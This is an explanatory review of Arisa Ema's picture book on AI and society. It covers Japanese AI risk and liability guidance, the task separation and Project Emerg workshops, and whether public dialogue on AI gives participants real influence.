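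The institute's *AI Governance Project AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group* published eleven fictional case studies between July 2021 and April 2022, on subjects including a driverless bus, cancer diagnosis and the prediction of reoffending. The technology company NEC tried the method in training, as Ito and Ito (2024) describe in *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel*. From April to July 2022, four students in two teams analysed hypothetical services in four workshops. Their comments suggested that the method helped them notice risks they would have missed alone and see why the parties must agree on their roles. With four students and no comparison group, the trial can't separate the effect of the method from that of discussing a case with other people. It also doesn't show whether services designed this way harm fewer people.

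### Who pays after an accident?

The RCModel assigns work before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't determine who must compensate people injured by the service. Japan's economy ministry (METI) addressed that question in its April 2026 *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which applies existing negligence and product liability rules. According to the ministry's overview, the guidance mainly concerns injured third parties, who often have no contract with the developer or the user. The ministry says that court decisions are scarce and that uncertainty about liability makes some organisations hesitate to use AI. A member surnamed Ema, probably the book's author, attended the first meeting of the ministry's study group, according to the minutes.

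METI's guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that people rely on in place of their own. Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *METI Publishes "Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability"*, give image generation as an example of the first and software that inspects products for visible defects as an example of the second. For the inspection software, they consider the inspection contractor's liability separately from the developer's, which makes sense because the two can be careless in different ways. A contractor might keep using the software after the product has changed, for instance, while a developer might overstate its accuracy.

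Chapter 6 also has a section on human involvement and responding to risk. Putting a person in charge is an easy way to assign responsibility, but it can be unfair to that person. In her 2018 essay, Ema discusses drivers who learned on ordinary cars and now have automatic braking and steering. They may trust these features too much, so she wants them to have opportunities to learn what the machine can't do. Similarly, a recruiter with one minute for each application can't really check the AI's judgement, even if the recruiter makes the final decision under the company's rules.

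### Governance beyond the law

The hiring case helps explain why Ema treats governance as a combination of technology, design, people's perceptions and institutions. The technology can record results for each group, and a well-designed screen can put a warning where recruiters will see it. Recruiters must also believe that the system makes mistakes, or they will ignore the warning. Institutions, such as an audit department or a court, give the company a reason to read the records and act on them, though a law alone would achieve little if nobody kept the records.

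Chapter 5 covers the design part of this combination, including interfaces, who develops and evaluates AI, and the pursuit of human-like conversation, appearance and behaviour. In her 2018 talk, Ema compared two Japanese companion devices, a virtual woman in a box and a device that moves around and is more like a child or pet. Both can recognise faces and connect to other devices, yet people react to them very differently. Some of Ema's colleagues called the woman in the box "immoral", while others liked the idea. They were reacting more to the relationship the design suggested than to the technology.

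Human-like design can also make it unclear who is responsible. Ema pointed out that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 ethical guidelines require an AI to follow the same rules as human members if it is to become a "member or a quasi-member of society". She thought people should consider closely what this means, since many human beings still lack sufficient rights. Another difficulty is practical, as an AI has no money to compensate anyone.

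According to her 2025 slides, Ema advises Kobe City on AI. The city's basic guidelines on AI, *神戸市におけるＡＩの活用等に関する基本指針*, tell officials to make clear where responsibility lies. On the city's risk assessment form, *AIリスクアセスメント ver1.00*, they must name the responsible official and state whether the AI will replace part of the existing work, support it or do something new.

Japan relied on voluntary guidance when the book came out. According to One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), the country's first AI law took full effect in September 2025 and contains no penalties, and the government committed in July 2026 to reviewing the rules continually. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the guidelines issued under the law in December 2025 are also voluntary.

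### Data in an emergency and military use

The book has a column on COVID-19 and data governance, but the contents list gives only its title. Contact tracing is a good example of the data governance problem. A phone app could send every encounter to a central server, which would help epidemiologists but also let the state see who met whom. Phones could instead store the encounters themselves and warn their owners directly, which reveals less but gives researchers less data. Either app needs a rule about when to delete the data, and people have to trust it enough to install it.

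Chapter 6 ends with dual use, the use of one technology for both civilian and military purposes. Software that finds stranded people in drone footage, for example, could also find soldiers. Controls on a finished product therefore come too late to prevent some of the risk. In her 2018 talk, Ema treated autonomous weapons as a matter of researchers' social responsibility, which she said applies in every field. Her 2019 guide puts lethal autonomous weapons under the heading "Prohibited, not considered as risk", which suggests she would ban them rather than weigh their benefits against their dangers.

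Governments have not gone that far. They have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade and still disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding.

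## How does the book try to involve the public, and does it work?

Ema wants consumers and users, as well as companies and developers, to help decide which future to aim for, according to her summary of Chapter 7 for the University of Tokyo. The chapter has sections on the future people want, design that includes or excludes people, design philosophy, and "What We Can Do".

The value trade-offs in Chapter 1 are a good reason to include the public. An engineer can calculate how much electricity a smart grid saves, but the people whose behaviour it steers are at least as entitled to judge whether the saving is worth it.

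However, the public is broader than "consumers and users," who can refuse to buy a smart speaker. It also includes people who can't refuse the AI used on them, such as job applicants screened by an employer's software and defendants given a risk score by a court. Ema knew the distinction, because her 2019 guide has a section on users and non-users. Chapter 7's section on inclusion and exclusion may cover these people, but the contents list gives only its title.

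### What the pictures are for

Ema says the illustrations and cartoons are meant to make the issues easy to understand. The cover shows animals in a boat, holding computers. Within the first twenty pages, one double-page spread covers the trade-offs and another covers the problems that AI causes. A spread suits a trade-off because the reader sees both sides at once, whereas a paragraph has to present one first. It also lets someone who has never heard of a neural network form an opinion before reaching the technical chapters.

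Pictures can also get people talking. Ema, Nagakura, Tanaka and colleagues (2017), in *Practice of creating a community to discuss Artificial Intelligence and society*, concluded that organisers should use things like art and humour to pose questions that people want to discuss. Kato and Kubota (2025) took a similar approach in *Practice of Imagining Others and Society Around AI Technologies*, giving visitors at two public events illustrated cards about AI products that don't exist yet so that people could imagine using the products in their own lives.

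Pictures can cause trouble in a book about bias because they have to be more specific than sentences. An illustrator drawing a carer has to decide whether the carer looks like a man or a woman, while a writer can just say "a carer". If every carer in a book is drawn as a woman, the pictures repeat the kind of stereotype Ema warns about.

### The task separation workshop

One of the book's columns covers the task separation workshop, a group exercise in which people sort everyday tasks by whether they want machines to do them. The exercise was already in Ema's 2019 guide. The contents list for the 2021 book gives only the column's title, but Ema explains the steps in her 2025 slides for schools.

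Participants begin with their feelings about AI, for which Ema offers three Japanese words: *wakuwaku* (excited) for technology that fits a person's values, *moyamoya* (uneasy) for technology that challenges them, and *iraira* (irritated) for technology that goes against them. Everyone then has 15 seconds to give their nickname and their impression of AI, without naming their university department. Participants address each other as "-san" regardless of rank. They may ask questions and change the subject but not criticise, an approach Ema calls dialogue rather than debate.

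The group then writes tasks on sticky notes. Ema supplies twelve to start with, including feeding a pet, choosing clothes, reading academic papers, listening to someone's complaints, helping a person in care with the toilet, voting, and sentencing a defendant. Participants add tasks from their own lives, such as things they have done since getting up that morning.

They place each note on a grid. The rows sort tasks by whether everyone wants to give them to a machine, nobody does, or the group can't agree. The columns sort them by whether a machine doing them in about ten years is technically possible, impossible or uncertain. The grid separates what people want from what machines can do. For example, a machine could easily cast someone's vote, but most groups would probably want to keep that task.

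When a group can't agree, Ema tells it to split the task. In her example, if one person looks forward to cooking every evening and another resents the time it takes, the "cooking" note goes in the row for disagreement. The group then replaces it with two notes, "making the meal" and "clearing the dishes". Both people may be glad to give the dishes to a machine, which leaves only the meal to discuss. If they still disagree about that, they can split it again into choosing the menu, chopping and seasoning. Part of the original disagreement arose because one person associated "cooking" with the pleasure of making the meal and the other with the dishes.

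At the end, a facilitator spends about a minute on each table's grid, telling everyone which notes caused arguments and which splits led to agreement.

Researchers can also study these preferences with a survey. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019) presents a set of 100 tasks and four factors that may affect whether people delegate one to AI: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. A survey reaches more people than the workshop and produces figures that researchers can compare. Workshop participants hear each other's reasons and may change their minds, but the result depends on who takes part. Six healthy students might quickly agree that a robot should help people in care use the toilet. Someone who needs that help might prefer a robot for privacy, or might dread losing one of their few human contacts each day.

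### Project Emerg

In January 2017, Ema and her colleagues also held two workshops for Project Emerg, whose name combines "emergency" and "emerging". Fifteen people came to the first and 27 to the second, including AI researchers, philosophers, lawyers, undergraduates, playwrights and novelists. The organisers asked them to imagine dystopias about five years ahead, reasoning that people's fears would reveal the society they wanted.

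The organisers had expected stories about accidents and crimes. During the discussions, though, participants came to think that the real dystopia was one in which everybody means well and the result is still terrible. Ema and colleagues found three structural causes:

- **New technology may not fit existing institutions.** Remote consultations and daily health monitoring could keep patients well, but the extra work could overwhelm doctors.
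- **Designers may accept harm to a few for the best overall result.** Software that reduces traffic jams, for instance, could steer many drivers without their noticing.
- **Users differ.** One person's convenience is another's invasion of privacy.

The authors observe that all three are already happening, and that these dystopias are duller than those in crime novels. That makes the exercise more useful, because a hospital manager can do something about overworked doctors. But people who share a fear don't always share the same values. Two people may both dread constant health monitoring, one out of concern for privacy and the other for the doctors. Better encryption would reassure only the first, so the organisers still have to ask people why they are afraid.

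Ema kept the theme of good intentions in her 2025 slides, where she quotes the proverb that the road to hell is paved with them. She pairs *Brave New World* with Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, about an internet company with a beautiful campus, generous benefits and the motto that privacy is theft.

Project Emerg also showed why such conversations are rare. Experts hesitate to discuss their work with people from other fields because they fear *enjō* (literally "going up in flames"), the Japanese word for an online pile-on. The authors wanted a place where people could "catch fire" safely, since angry reactions sometimes improve research.

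### What did the 2016–2020 project achieve?

From November 2016 to March 2020, Ema led a larger JST-funded project with the same aim. She reported the results in *多様な価値への気づきを支援するシステムとその研究体制の構築* (2020) ("Building a System to Support Awareness of Diverse Values, and a Research Structure for It"). The team studied clashes between groups with different values, such as a dispute over a paper about fan fiction at a computing conference. It also interviewed people about AI in farming, medicine and care, and recorded the memories of researchers from the 1980s AI boom.

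Most of the project's events were discussions among specialists, with 20 to 50 people. The largest was a French-Japanese debate in 2019 on medical AI and the "augmented human", which drew about 180. The main event for the public took place in September 2017 at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. Ema (2018), in *AI and Society*, counts roughly 60 members of the public, including student facilitators, while the project report gives about 70 participants. The speakers included a lawyer, a journalist and a player of the board game Go. Participants used emojis and short comments to map their feelings about subjects such as emotional robots and dual use.

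The team also built software that shows each group what the others are discussing in real time, so that groups can pick up points from each other. At the Miraikan event, people had to type in the comments, which proved impractical, so the team added speech recognition the following year. By the end, the system ran reliably, but outsiders still needed the team's help to use it.

According to Ema, the public event made participants realise how differently people picture and define AI. In questionnaires, people who attended the project's events said they valued seeing other points of view set out. This is weak evidence, because people who choose to spend a Saturday discussing AI probably like discussing it. The team had planned to measure quantitatively whether participants became more aware of other people's values, but Ema reports that it did not do so. She also says that the team had not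 tested whether its approach would work elsewhere.

### The book's reach

A Taiwanese edition came out in 2022. Its subtitle is about gaining technological literacy and strengthening logic, creativity and thinking, so the publisher seems to have marketed the book more for self-improvement than as an invitation to choose a future together. Ema wrote in 2023 that a Korean version was in progress, but it does not appear to have come out.

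No study seems to have tested how the book affects its readers, and independent reviews are hard to find. There is better evidence that teachers and students have used Ema's methods. In February 2025 she presented the task separation workshop to schools through a programme of Japan's education ministry, and told them that school is one of the places where people can hold such dialogues. Her slides also cite a paper she wrote with Takeyo Todo on using a workshop in programming education. Since 2017 she has taught a graduate course on AI and society that is half lectures and half group work. But the workshop is older than the picture book, so all of this could have happened without the book.

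### Does taking part give people any power?

A reader can finish Chapter 7 with a well-considered opinion and still have no say in which software her employer buys. Much the same is true of people who attend a workshop. In August 2024, Ema and her colleagues held a Tokyo session of the Global AI Dialogues, a series led by the Technical University of Munich with other sessions in Germany and Nigeria. About 60 people took part, according to Tokyo College's *Event Report* (2024).

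The organisers sent out reading material in advance and divided participants into groups of five or six. Each group tried a demonstration, then discussed generative AI, face recognition or systems for responding to child abuse. It then asked a "what if" question, listed what might happen, and rated how likely and how good or bad each event would be. Finally, the group chose a goal for society and worked backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

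This exercise is more demanding than sorting sticky notes, and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, commented at the end. But Tokyo College mentions no promise by her institute, or by any company, to act on the results. Researchers were to analyse the results next.

Critics could go further and argue that such events help to sell technology, because a company can point to a friendly discussion as a sign of public consent. Ema has a good answer. In the description of her graduate course, the University of Tokyo's *AI and Society Dialogue*, she asks what kind of society people are aiming for and what technology and people can do to achieve it, and she rejects the question of how to get society to accept technology. Her workshop also has a row for tasks that people refuse to give to machines, which a dialogue that only sought acceptance would not need.

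Research on public participation suggests a reply to the complaint about power. Kato and Kubota say that members of the public notice things experts overlook, and that a dialogue can teach participants something even when no political decision depends on it. Their own exercise supports the first point. In November 2023, 173 people each spent 10 to 30 minutes on worksheets about who would gain and who would suffer if an imagined AI product became common. One product warned drivers of things they had missed. A participant suggested that once most cars had it, people might blame a driver who caused an accident without it, even if that driver couldn't afford it. An engineer testing the product's accuracy could easily miss this harm because it falls on someone who doesn't use the product.

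In the same exercise, participants who wrote about people unlike themselves often fell back on the familiar worry that AI takes jobs. Kato and Kubota warn that imagining absent people can hide what those people need, and they recommend more effort to involve them directly. Ema has moved in that direction with *Bunshin robot to no Tsukiaikata* (2024), her book for young readers on avatar robots, which draws on her work with "pilots", the people who operate such robots remotely.

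Ema's project was better at getting ideas to people who could act on them than its public events suggest. The National Diet Library, which serves Japan's parliament, commissioned the team to study AI and employment. The study included cases from the team's field research, and the team briefed members of parliament. Ema also joined a World Health Organization expert group on AI in health in 2019 and planned to share what the team had learned about medical AI. In these cases, though, the public's influence depended on a well-connected researcher who chose what to pass on.

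Public bodies could make that influence less dependent on one person. Before a workshop on software for child abuse cases, for example, the agency that plans to use it could promise to answer every proposal in writing and give reasons for any it rejects. Participants still couldn't block the software, but they could hold the agency to its answers.
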